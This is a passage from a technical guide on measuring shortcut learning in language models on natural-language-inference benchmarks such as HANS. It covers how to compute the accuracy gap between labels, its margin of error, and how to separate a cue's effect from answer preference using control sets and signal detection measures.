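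Models do not always answer with the labels they are given. With full instructions and the codes A4 and B6, ChatGPT sometimes replied "yes" or "no" instead. Its accuracy with four examples was 44.7%, below chance, possibly because some of these replies counted as errors.

The scoring rule matters most when unusable replies are more common for one label. Suppose a model gets 450 of 500 entailment items right (90%). On 500 non-entailment items, it answers "non-entailment" 350 times, "entailment" 100 times and "it is unclear" 50 times. If the tester counts the unclear replies as errors, accuracy on non-entailment is 70% and D is 20 points. Dropping them gives 78% and 12 points, and counting them as "non-entailment", which is arguably what they mean, gives 80% and 10 points.

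Dropping unusable replies can also leave too little to analyse. *BiasICL* (2025), a study of models that classify medical images, left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in one chest X-ray experiment because the model too often declined to answer. There is no settled standard for such choices. When NIST, the US standards institute, called for comments in 2026 on its draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A tester should at least publish the rule for handling unusable replies and the number of them for each label.

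### In-context examples

Solved examples in the prompt can themselves create an accuracy gap between labels. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes models' known tendencies to favour the most common label among the examples and the labels that come last.

An extreme label imbalance among the examples in a prompt can produce the same pattern as a complete shortcut. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models on simple tasks, such as deciding whether a description fits a dog or a cat. When all eight examples had the same label, accuracy on test items with the other label was at most 12%. With balanced examples, it was 51% to 86%. Qwen3-8B was still right 42% of the time when seven of the eight examples had the misleading label, but scored 0% when all eight did. Instruction-tuned models showed the effect too, though the usual chat format reduced it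 to an 18-point gap in one of them.

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten orders of each of ten example sets across several tasks and models. Reordering the same examples changed accuracy by an average standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points, almost as much as the 2.3 points from using different examples. For GPT-5-nano, order had a slightly larger effect than the choice of examples. These figures are for overall accuracy, which can understate the effect on D. If a new order makes a model answer "entailment" on another 5% of the items with each label, its overall accuracy on a balanced set stays the same, but D rises by 10 points.

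The source of the examples can matter more than either. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on HANS with no examples, with three examples from MNLI, and with examples from the same HANS subset as the test items. The table shows D, calculated from their per-label accuracies.

| Examples in the prompt | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14 points | 0 | 27 |
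| From MNLI | 55 | 68 | 87 |
| From the HANS subset | −4 | 25 | 47 |

On the word-overlap items, the model shows no sign of a shortcut without examples, but a severe one when three MNLI examples are added to the prompt. Three examples cannot be split evenly between two labels, so the labels in the prompt may explain part of the change. Sun and colleagues used 16 examples and balanced their labels as far as possible, but drew them from the rest of HANS, where the same templates recur, so a model could learn the answer to a template from the prompt. A zero-shot test gives the cleanest main result, if the model can produce usable answers without examples. Few-shot tests should use equal numbers of examples for each label, present them in several orders, and avoid examples that share a template with the test items.

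### Items that models have seen or find harder

HANS has been public since 2019, so developers may have used it, or items like it, for tuning. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items built from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100% for both labels, and D fell to zero. But the model had not fully lost the shortcut. On a separate set of long comparisons with high overlap ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), its accuracy was 100% on entailments and 33% on non-entailments.

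Models can also learn a new shortcut from the templates. In another experiment, the researchers added HANS-like items to the training data but left out some templates. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that were entailments. The added data still contained passives that were not entailments, so the model had probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment". A low D on HANS is therefore convincing only if the model also does well on new constructions. Changing only the nouns and verbs isn't enough, because the added training items already differed from the test items.

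Collecting natural sentences does not remove this risk. For the Wikipedia part of PAWS, Zhang and colleagues made some pairs by swapping words and others by translating sentences into German and back. Swapping produced non-paraphrases 88% of the time, while back translation produced paraphrases 95% of the time. A model that recognised translated wording could have guessed the label from that alone. The researchers reduced this problem by pairing swapped sentences with back-translated ones, which added non-paraphrases that also had translated wording. The Quora part, which Sun and colleagues used, contains only swapped pairs.

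Finally, the items for one label may be harder to understand. In HANS, most word-overlap templates come in matched pairs, such as one passive template for each label, but the subsequence templates are less well matched. Their entailments include easy cases such as "Happy professors mentioned the lawyer", while their non-entailments include sentences that readers tend to misread at first, such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager". After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in an earlier experiment made a similar mistake and said that Jerry had played the violin.

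A comparison with human accuracy can reveal such a difference. Crowd workers were similarly accurate on the two HANS labels, but that could hide differences between templates. Their averages also reflect only the more careful workers, because McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%, which suggests that the intended answers are correct.

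### Checklist

1. Define the cue so that a program can detect it.
2. Use training data to predict the favoured label, and write the prediction down.
3. Give every item the cue, and use equal numbers for each label and, where possible, each template.
4. Match the constructions used for the two labels, and have people answer a sample of both.
5. Offer two answers for a two-label test, and fix the prompts before running any model.
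6. Decide how to score unusable replies, and count them separately for each label.
7. Run the test zero-shot if possible. Otherwise balance the in-context examples and vary their order.
8. Search any published tuning data for the test items, and include new constructions.
9. Build a control set without the cue, with the same task, prompt and labels.

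## Computing the decline and its margin of error

A run on a balanced test set comes down to two accuracies. Let H be the accuracy on the favoured label and N the accuracy on the disfavoured label. Overall accuracy A and the decline D are then:

- A = (H + N)/2
- D = H − N

If a paper publishes only A and D, a reader can recover the two accuracies:

- H = A + D/2
- N = A − D/2

On an unbalanced test set, ordinary overall accuracy gives more weight to the more common label, so these formulas hold only if A is the plain average of H and N.

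### What D says about the answers

Let *p* be the share of all items to which the model gives the favoured label. It gives that label to a share H of the favoured-label items, where it is right, and to a share 1 − N of the disfavoured-label items, where it is wrong. Each label accounts for half of the items, so

*p* = (H + 1 − N)/2 = (1 + D)/2, which gives D = 2*p* − 1.

A tester could therefore compute D for HANS without checking any answers against the key. If a model answers "entailment" 631 times out of 1,000, D is 26 points, no matter which items it gave that answer to.

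D thus measures how unevenly a model's answers are split between the two labels and does not, on its own, show whether they are right. A perfect model, one that guesses and one that gets every item wrong all answer "entailment" about half of the time, so all three have a D of about zero. A model with a D of 50 points answers "entailment" on 75% of items, and its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Separating a shortcut from a general preference for "entailment" requires a control set and two further measures, sensitivity (how well the model distinguishes the labels) and criterion (how readily it gives one of them).

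The identity assumes a usable reply to every item. If a share *u* of the replies to disfavoured-label items is unusable and the tester counts those replies as errors, D becomes 2*p* − 1 + *u*. A model that often refuses to answer non-entailment items can therefore show a decline without favouring "entailment".

### The 2024 comparison of three model pairs

Sun and colleagues paired ChatGPT with the base model GPT-3 davinci, Alpaca-7B with LLaMA-7B, and Flan-T5-XXL with T5-XXL. They tested all six models on 1,000 HANS items, 500 for each label, with 16 in-context examples. GPT-3 and LLaMA could not do the task zero-shot, but T5 could, because its pretraining included tasks in a similar text format.

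The table gives their overall accuracies and declines, along with H and N calculated from those figures. Where they marked a result "no decline", only a range can be calculated.

| Model | Examples | Overall (A) | D | Entailment (H) | Non-entailment (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 16 | 56.65% | 1.00 | 57% | 56% |
| Alpaca-7B | 0 | 51.30% | 32.47 | 68% | 35% |
| Alpaca-7B | 16 | 49.60% | 40.13 | 70% | 30% |
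| T5-XXL (base) | 0 | 69.50% | no decline | 39–69.5% | 69.5–100% |
| T5-XXL (base) | 16 | 50.00% | no decline | 0–50% | 50–100% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0 | 72.60% | 54.80 | 100% | 45% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 16 | 75.33% | 49.33 | 100% | 51% |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 16 | 63.00% | no decline | 26–63% | 63–100% |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 72.20% | 26.27 | 85% | 59% |
| ChatGPT | 16 | 75.40% | 15.87 | 83% | 67% |

The zero-shot overall accuracies of Flan-T5 and ChatGPT differ by less than half a point, but their errors were distributed very differently. Flan-T5 got every entailment item right and slightly under half of the non-entailment items. ChatGPT made mistakes on both labels, though nearly three times as many on non-entailment. Alpaca's overall accuracy is near chance, but it scored 68% on one label and 35% on the other, which random guessing would not produce.

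In-context examples had no consistent effect on the decline. They raised it by about 8 points for Alpaca but lowered it by 5 for Flan-T5 and 10 for ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues concluded that examples do not effectively solve the problem.

The two accuracies also allow a rough estimate of what each model was doing. Suppose, as before, that a model follows the cue on a share *c* of items and is right with probability *r* on the rest, whatever the label. Then

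*c* = D and *r* = N/(1 − D).

On this assumption, zero-shot Flan-T5 followed the cue on 55% of items and was right on all the others. ChatGPT followed it on 26% and was right on 80% of the others. Alpaca followed it on 32% and was right on only 52% of the others, so it was practically guessing on those. These percentages are inferred rather than measured directly. Flan-T5 could equally have compared the sentences on every item and answered "non-entailment" only when the difference in meaning was easy for it to detect.

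### How many of the errors follow the cue

D has a ceiling that depends on overall accuracy. Since H cannot exceed 100%, A + D/2 cannot exceed 1. The same argument applies to N when D is negative, so for any model with an overall accuracy of at least 50%,

|D| ≤ 2(1 − A).

A model with 98% accuracy cannot have a decline of more than 4 points, even if all its mistakes follow the cue. Comparing its D with a weaker model's could make the shortcut look solved when the stronger model just makes fewer mistakes of every kind.

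A second measure, the share of errors that follow the cue, avoids this problem. An error follows the cue if the model gives the favoured label to a disfavoured-label item. Such errors make up (1 − N)/2 of all items, and errors of both kinds make up 1 − A. Dividing the first by the second and substituting A − D/2 for N gives

share of errors that follow the cue = 1/2 + D/(4(1 − A)).

The share is 50% when the errors are evenly split between the labels and 100% when D is at its ceiling. The formula assumes that every reply is usable, because an unusable reply is an error that follows no cue. The table applies the formula to the zero-shot results, with error counts rounded to whole items.

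| Model | D | Ceiling on D | Errors on entailment | Errors on non-entailment | Share that follow the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 54.8 | 54.8 | 0 | 274 | 100% |
| Alpaca-7B | 32.5 | 97.4 | 162 | 325 | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 26.3 | 55.6 | 73 | 205 | 74% |

Flan-T5 ranks first on both measures, but Alpaca and ChatGPT swap ranks. Alpaca has a larger decline than ChatGPT because it makes many more errors that follow the cue. It also makes more than twice as many errors in the other direction, so a smaller share of its errors follows the cue.

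D indicates how often the cue changes an answer better than the error share does. The error share describes only the model's mistakes, so it can be high even when the cue changes few answers. For instance, a model that scores 100% on entailment and 98% on non-entailment has a D of only 2 points, although all its errors follow the cue. Reporting H and N lets readers compute both measures.

### What "no decline" can hide

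Sun and colleagues printed a backslash instead of a number wherever they found no decline. They printed positive gaps as small as 0.20 points, so the backslash seems to stand for zero and every negative gap. A negative gap means the model did better on non-entailment examples and answered "non-entailment" more than half the time.

Given GPT-3's overall accuracy of 63%, its mark is consistent with any D from 0 to −74 points. At 0, it would have scored 63% on both labels. At −74, it would have got every non-entailment item right but only 26% of the entailment items, answering "entailment" on 13% of all items. It would not have followed the overlap cue on more than half the items in either case, but its answers would have been split evenly between the two labels only in the first.

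The result for T5 with 16 examples is the most ambiguous. Its accuracy was exactly 50.00%, so it could have been guessing or answering "non-entailment" to everything. The constant answer is more likely, because a model that flipped a coin for each item would get exactly 500 out of 1,000 right only about 2.5% of the time, while a model that always gave the same answer would do so every time. That answer could not have been "entailment", because that would have produced a D of 100 points.

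Replacing negative values with a mark also makes it impossible to average D correctly over models or prompts. If one prompt gives a D of 10 points and another gives −10, the average is zero, but a reader who sees "10" and "no decline" would count the second as zero and calculate an average of 5. A table of results should show the sign and value of every D.

### The margin of error

The items in a test are a sample of those the tester could have used, and another sample would give a somewhat different D. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) sets out the standard formulas for language-model tests. The two labels have separate items, so their sampling errors are independent and their variances add up. With *n* items per label, the standard error of D is

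SE(D) = √(H(1 − H)/*n* + N(1 − N)/*n*).

The 95% confidence interval is D ± 1.96 × SE(D). If a tester drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true decline.

For zero-shot ChatGPT, H is 0.853, N is 0.591 and *n* is 500. The standard error is √(0.00025 + 0.00048) = 0.027, so the margin is about ±5 points and the interval runs from 21 to 32. The margin is ±6 for Alpaca and ±4 for Flan-T5, so all three zero-shot intervals lie well above zero. LLaMA's decline of 1 point has a margin of ±6, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

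The decline, D, is harder to measure precisely than overall accuracy, A. A is half the sum of H and N, so its standard error is half that of D, and a tester would need four times as many items to measure D as precisely as A. ChatGPT's overall accuracy, for example, has a margin of error of only ±2.7 points.

The PAWS paraphrase test had only 150 items per label. With ordinary instructions and 16 examples, ChatGPT's decline was 14.3 ± 9 points, a range entirely above zero. With 32 examples it was 7.0 ± 9 points, which is compatible with no decline.

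Before a test, the tester does not know H and N but can plan for the worst case, in which both are 50%.

| Items per label | Largest margin on D |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±19.6 points |
| 100 | ±13.9 |
| 150 | ±11.3 |
| 500 | ±6.2 |
| 1,000 | ±4.4 |
| 5,000 | ±2.0 |

Splitting the results by rule makes each estimate of D less precise. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) used 100 HANS items for each combination of rule and label. This represents the three rules equally, but the margin of error on D could be as large as ±14 points for a single rule, compared with ±8 for all three together.

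Alpaca's zero-shot decline is 6.2 points larger than ChatGPT's. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be √(5.9² + 5.3²), or about ±8 points, so we could not tell which model has the larger decline. The difference in error share is about 7 points with a margin of nearly 6, so it is only just distinguishable from zero.

Testing both models on the same items can give a more precise estimate. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and computing the standard error from those differences. Some items are hard for both models, and the subtraction cancels out that shared difficulty. For a difference between two declines, the tester computes the standard error separately for each label and then adds the two variances. If Alpaca's and ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.5 within each label, the margin would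 fall to just under ±6 points, slightly less than the difference between their declines. This calculation requires each model's answers to individual items, which is a good reason to publish them.

**Accuracies of 0% or 100%.** Flan-T5 got all 500 entailment items right, so H(1 − H) is zero and the formula assigns no uncertainty to H. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises this behaviour. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which only works well for large samples. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and the results were worse with fewer items.

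They recommend the Wilson interval for a single accuracy. When a model gets all *n* items right, its lower limit is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), which is 99.2% for 500 items but 84% for 20. For a difference between two accuracies, they recommend a Bayesian method that takes a few lines of code:

1. For each label, draw a random value from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of right answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers.
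2. Subtract the disfavoured-label value from the favoured-label value.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

For Flan-T5, the Bayesian interval is about 50 to 59 points, almost the same as the one from the usual formula. The choice of method matters more for small tests of strong models. If a model gets 100 out of 100 right on both labels, the usual formula gives a D of zero with a margin of error of zero, while the Bayesian interval is about ±3 points.

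### When items share a template

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. HANS items are not, because those from the same template differ only in details such as the nouns and verbs. A model that gets one passive sentence wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, so the second item adds little information.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a score varies when mathematics problems share templates. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score's standard deviation across samples was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

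A standard formula from survey statistics gives the approximate size of the effect. If there are *m* items per template, the variance is larger than the usual formula suggests by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores of two items from the same template. If ρ is 0, the items are independent. If it is 1, each template counts as a single item, however many versions of it the tester uses.

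McCoy and colleagues published BERT's HANS accuracy for each template. On the 15 non-entailment templates, accuracy ranged from 0% to 50%, with an average of 12.1% and a standard deviation of 15.7 points. On the 15 entailment templates, the average was 98.0% and the standard deviation 5.9 points, so D is 85.9 points. The usual formula, which treats the 15,000 items per label as the sample, gives a margin of ±0.6 points. If the templates are treated as the sample, the standard error is √((15.7² + 5.9²)/15) = 4.3 points and the margin is ±8.5 points, about fifteen times larger.

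The right margin depends on the claim. The ±0.6 margin suits a claim about these 30 templates alone, because the test covered all of them. A claim that BERT relies on word overlap in general needs the wider margin, because the templates are then examples of a much larger range of constructions. Even the wider margin is approximate, because McCoy and colleagues chose the templates deliberately rather than at random.

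The 2024 samples had about 33 items per template. BERT's results on non-entailment imply a ρ of about 0.22, which at that sample size would make the variance eight times as large and the margin nearly three times as wide. If ChatGPT had the same ρ on both labels, its zero-shot decline would be 26 ± 15 points, which is still above zero but far too imprecise to compare with Alpaca's. The tuned models' true ρ could be higher or lower, and estimating it would require results for each template.

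The usual way to compute such a margin is to resample whole templates, a form of bootstrap. The tester draws 15 favoured-label templates at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and does the same for the disfavoured label. The tester then computes D from all the items in the drawn templates. After several thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the D values is the interval. If each template has a counterpart with the other label, as the passive templates do, the tester should draw the two together. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that can resample whole clusters of items in this way and compute Wilson intervals.

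Resampling works poorly with very few templates. In Qiu's experiment, the template bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with 10. HANS has 15 per label, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. If the total number of items is fixed, it is better to write more templates than to generate more items from each.

### Prompts and repeated runs

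Sun and colleagues report two different results for ChatGPT on the same test set with 16 examples. In one table, its accuracy is 75.40% and the decline is 15.87 points. In another, its accuracy is 72.35% and the decline is 23.10 points. Accuracy on entailment is nearly the same in both tables, at 83% and 84%, so almost all of the difference comes from non-entailment, where accuracy is 67% in the first table and 61% in the second.

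Different samples of items could only just explain a gap of 7 points. But if the researchers used the same 1,000 items both times, most of that sampling error would cancel out, and the cause would more likely be the wording of the prompt, the choice of examples or randomness in ChatGPT's answers. The paper also reports ChatGPT's declines with ordinary instructions and 4, 8, 32 and 64 examples. They range from 20 to 27 points, so 15.87 is the lowest of six similar results. The researchers cited this lowest figure when they said ChatGPT had the most potential to solve shortcut learning.

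The figures seem to be averages. With 500 items per label, D from a single run must be a multiple of 0.2 points. 15.87 is not, but it would fit an average over three runs. Averaging reduces the noise from individual runs but leaves the items unchanged, so the margins calculated above remain a reasonable guide to sampling error.

Adding more items does not remove the error that comes from the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the variance of a result into parts that shrink with the number of items and parts that shrink only with the number of prompts, among others. In a simplified form with just these two sources,

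total variance = (standard error from items)² + (standard deviation between prompts)²/V,

where V is the number of prompts. Suppose that rewording the prompt changes D with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is about what the two ChatGPT results would suggest if prompts were the only cause. With one prompt and 500 items per label, the margin is ±11 points. Ten times as many items would reduce it only to ±10, but running five prompts on the original items would bring it down to ±7.

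Prompts do not always matter this much. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% over four prompts, and prompts accounted for under 3% of the variance in the result. But those figures are for overall accuracy. The two ChatGPT results differ by only 3 points in overall accuracy but by more than twice as much in D.

Strict scoring can also make a model look more sensitive to prompts than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the variation between prompts came from scoring methods that rejected correct answers worded in unexpected ways. The variation fell substantially when a language model judged the answers instead. A tester who finds that D varies with the prompt should therefore first check whether the number of unusable replies varies too.

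The prompts in an average should ask the same question in different words. Messing requires the task, the answer format and the scoring method to stay the same. That excludes prompts that steer a model towards looking for entailment, contradiction or missing information, which Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*. They measured how each prompt changed the accuracy on a label and how often the model gave that label. On a balanced test with two labels, the change in D is twice the change in how often the model gives the label. Prompts that replace "yes" and "no" with arbitrary codes also need separate results, because they change the answer format.

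Even a well-averaged D describes only one trained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI items. On HANS items with the subject and object swapped, where the right answer is non-entailment, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A difference in D between two models can therefore arise by chance during training, and testing them on more items or prompts will not reveal that.

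## Separating the cue from a general preference for one answer

Every HANS item has the overlap, so the rules "overlap means yes" and "usually say yes" can produce the same D. The second rule is an **answer preference**, a tendency to give one label whatever the input. The declines that Sun and colleagues measured in ChatGPT, Alpaca and Flan-T5 could come from either rule or both.

BERT's failure on HANS in 2019 was still informative because BERT had also been tested on MNLI, where few items have the cue. MNLI has three labels in roughly equal numbers, so a model that always answered "entailment" would score about 33%. The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested scored 84%. Even if all its errors had been wrong "entailment" answers, it would have made them on only about a quarter of the neutral and contradiction pairs. On the non-entailment items in HANS, it wrongly answered "entailment"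 84% to 96% of the time. A fixed preference for "entailment" can't explain both results, so something about the HANS items must have triggered the answer.

Overlap is the obvious explanation, but HANS sentences are also artificial and hard, so BERT might have defaulted to "entailment" whenever it was unsure. A cleaner comparison would change the overlap and as little else as possible. The 2024 tests had no items without the cue, so they allow neither kind of comparison.

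### Subtracting the decline on a control set

The main remedy is a **control set**, which has the same task, prompt and labels but lacks the cue. The tester computes D on both sets, with the same label as the favoured one, and subtracts:

effect of the cue = D on the cue set − D on the control set.

Suppose two models both score 85% on entailment and 59% on non-entailment when the cue is present, about what ChatGPT scored in 2024. The control results in this table are invented.

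| | Entailment | Non-entailment | D | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, cue set | 85% | 59% | 26 | |
| Model 1, control set | 80% | 60% | 20 | 6 points |
| Model 2, control set | 72% | 70% | 2 | 24 points |

The first model favors "entailment" almost as much without the cue as with it, so most of its accuracy decline comes from a general preference for that answer. The second model has almost no preference unless the cue is present.

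A control set can also reveal a shortcut that doesn't show up in D on the cue set alone. If a model's D is zero on the cue set but −25 on the control set, its answers are biased toward "non-entailment" without the cue, and the cue raises D by 25 points by shifting them toward "entailment".

The subtraction slightly understates how often a model follows the cue, because the preference would have produced some of the same answers. Suppose a model gives the favoured label because of this preference on a share *b* of items, independently follows the cue on a share *k*, and otherwise answers according to the meaning. Its D is *b* on the control set and *b* + *k*(1 − *b*) on the cue set, so the difference is *k*(1 − *b*). Dividing this difference by 1 − *b* gives *k*, which is 7.5% for the first model and 24.5% for the second.

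The difference depends on four accuracies, so it is less precise than a single D. With 500 items per label in each set, the margin of error is about ±8 points for both models. The second model's difference of 24 points is clearly above zero, but the first model's difference of 6 points is not. Reducing the margin to ±4 points would take about 2,000 items per label in each set.

Removing a cue can also push the model toward the other answer. A model that has learned to associate overlap with entailment may treat new words in the hypothesis as a sign of non-entailment. D on the control set would then be too low to represent the model's general preference, and the difference would measure the combined effect of high and low overlap.

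### Matching the items

The control set should be about as hard as the cue set. An answer preference mostly affects items where the model gives the possible answers similar probabilities, so it produces a smaller D on easy items. If the control items are easier, subtracting their D removes too little of the preference's effect, and the tester attributes the rest to the cue.

In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) dealt with a similar problem in question answering. They split a test set by a suspected cue, such as how close the answer was to words from the question, and compared a model's performance on the two parts. Some of the gap could come from natural differences in difficulty, so they computed the same gap for human annotators and treated a reduction in the model's gap as meaningful only down to the human level. They also reported performance on the part where the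 model did worse, because a model can narrow the gap just by getting worse on the other part.

Human accuracy on a sample of both sets would reveal a large mismatch in NLI too, but items that people find equally hard may not be equally hard for a model.

Minimal pairs, items that differ in only one respect, give tighter control. The two items in the top row of the next table, which McCoy and colleagues use to introduce the overlap problem, differ only in who paid whom. The bottom row is an invented extension that keeps the premises but rewords the hypothesis so that not all of its words appear in them.

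| | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | The judge was paid by the actor. → The actor paid the judge. | The actor was paid by the judge. → The actor paid the judge. |
| Partial overlap | The judge was paid by the actor. → The actor gave money to the judge. | The actor was paid by the judge. → The actor gave money to the judge. |

Examples in the same row have the same overlap but different labels, and examples in the same column have the same label but different overlap. The match is imperfect because the bottom row also requires knowing that paying someone means giving them money. In addition, four of the seven words in that row's hypothesis still occur in the premise, which could push a model that responds to the degree of overlap toward "entailment".

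Pairs that differ only in the label are easier to write in large numbers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used sets of 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement. In the simplest set, the statements in each pair differed in a single geographical fact.

Matched items also make the estimate more precise. Since D = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of answers that give the favoured label, the effect of the cue is twice the change in *p*. With matched items, that change depends only on the answers that flip. Suppose that adding the cue to 1,000 items flips 60 answers to "entailment" and 30 to "non-entailment". The net change in *p* is 3 points, so the effect of the cue is 6 points, as for the first model above. The margin of error is about ±4 points instead of ±8 with the same number of items, because the 910 unchanged answers add no noise.

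### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory offers another way to separate ability from preference. In its standard form, it assumes that a judge has some amount of evidence for "yes" on each item and answers "yes" when that evidence exceeds a threshold. **Sensitivity**, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the evidence lies, on average, for items whose correct answer is "yes" and items whose correct answer is "no". The **criterion**, c, measures where the threshold is.

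In an NLI test, the hit rate is H, the model's accuracy on entailment items. The false-alarm rate, F, is its error rate on non-entailment items, 1 − N. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Spreadsheets have a built-in function for it. A d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell the labels apart. A c of 0 means that it favours neither answer, and a negative c means that it leans towards "yes", here "entailment". Some publications leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c. (This c has nothing to do with the share of items *c* in earlier formulas.)

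In the 2024 zero-shot test, ChatGPT had a hit rate of 0.853 and a false-alarm rate of 0.409. The corresponding z values are 1.05 and −0.23, so

- d′ = 1.05 + 0.23 = 1.28
- c = −(1.05 − 0.23)/2 = −0.41.

ChatGPT could distinguish the labels moderately well and leaned towards "entailment".

D depends on both quantities. The next table keeps c at ChatGPT's value of −0.41 and changes only d′.

| d′ | Entailment | Non-entailment | Overall | D |
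|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 34% | 50% | 32 |
| 1.28 | 85% | 59% | 72% | 26 |
| 2 | 92% | 72% | 82% | 20 |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 92% | 11 |

D falls by about two thirds from the first row to the last, although the bias towards "entailment" stays the same. A stronger model may therefore show a smaller decline only because its judgement is better, even if it is just as biased.

This also shows how much an easy control set can mislead. Suppose a model has a criterion of −0.41 on both sets, so the cue does not shift it, but a d′ of 1.28 on the cue set and 3 on the control set. Its declines would be 26 points on the cue set and 11 on the control set, and subtracting them would suggest that the cue has a 15-point effect. Comparing the criteria would correctly show no difference. For the two invented models above, the criterion is −0.40 on the cue set, and −0.29 and −0.03 on their control sets,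 so the cue shifts it by −0.11 in the first model and −0.38 in the second. A tester with a control set can report this shift next to the difference in D.

Applying the formulas to older results changes how some models compare. The table uses the zero-shot HANS results for the 2024 models and BERT's average over all 30 HANS templates.

| Model | H | F | D | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 0.675 | 0.649 | 32 | 0.07 | −0.42 |
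| ChatGPT | 0.853 | 0.409 | 26 | 1.28 | −0.41 |
| BERT | 0.980 | 0.879 | 86 | 0.88 | −1.61 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 1.000 | 0.548 | 55 | 2.97 | −1.61 |

Alpaca's D is 6 points larger than ChatGPT's, but the two models lean towards "entailment" by almost exactly the same amount. Alpaca's decline is larger because it can barely tell the labels apart. BERT and Flan-T5 also share a criterion, though their declines differ by 31 points. BERT's figures are rough because they pool templates on which its accuracy varied widely.

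None of these criteria shows whether the cue causes the lean. If a model treats word overlap as evidence for entailment, it adds a similar amount of evidence to every HANS item, because every item has full overlap. This has the same effect on the answers as lowering the threshold for entailment by that amount. A criterion measured only on cue items therefore mixes the shortcut with the general answer preference, as D does, so it also needs a control set.

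**Rates of 0 or 1.** Flan-T5 got every entailment item right, so its hit rate is 1, and z(1) is infinite. The log-linear correction, one of several that Stanislaw and Todorov describe, adds 0.5 to each label's number of "yes" answers and 1 to its number of items. This changes Flan-T5's hit rate from 500/500 to 500.5/501, and the table uses the corrected value. A large d′ from a perfect hit rate is only a rough estimate, because it depends on the size of the test. With a tenth as many items and the same rates, d′ would be about 2.2 instead of 2.97.

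The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation for both labels. If this assumption is wrong, d′ can change when only the threshold moves. Graded ratings can be used to test the assumption, but a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot.

The probabilities a language model gives to the answer words can serve as graded ratings. Laubrock used the difference between the two answers' log probabilities to compute the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen item with one label scores higher than a randomly chosen item with the other. The formula d′ = √2 × z(AUC) converts this to a sensitivity that does not depend on the threshold. Laubrock also varied the order of the answer options and told models what share of the items had each label. In theory, both changes should move c and leave d′ unchanged, so they test whether the two measures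 vary independently for a given model.

In a pilot test in the same study, four commercial models had to decide whether people or AI had written short German chat messages. None identified more than 16% of the AI messages as AI with any version of the prompt. But when Claude Opus 4.6 also rated its confidence, its ratings had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. It could therefore partly distinguish the two kinds of message, even though its strong preference for answering "human" made it mislabel most of the AI ones.

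### Two measures of answer preference

In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) studied answer preferences in ten language models on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They used two measures, one based on the accuracy for each label and the other on probabilities.

The first is the relative standard deviation of per-label accuracy, or **RSD**. It is the standard deviation of the per-label accuracies divided by overall accuracy. With two balanced labels, each accuracy lies |D|/2 from the average, so

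RSD = |D|/(2A),

where A is overall accuracy. It is 0 when both accuracies are equal and 1 when a model always gives the same answer. On the zero-shot HANS test, it is 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.32 for Alpaca and 0.38 for Flan-T5.

RSD works with any number of labels, but with two labels it carries less information than D and A reported separately, because it drops the sign of D. It also rises when accuracy falls, even if D stays the same. Reif and Schwartz found that the Llama 2 models had average RSDs of 0.6 or more with at most two examples in the prompt, and still around 0.4 with eight. On a two-label test, a model with an accuracy of 96% on one label and 24% on the other would have an RSD of 0.6.

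The second measure, **BiasScore**, compares the average probability a model gives each label with an even split:

BiasScore = ½ × Σ |average probability of the label − 1/number of labels|.

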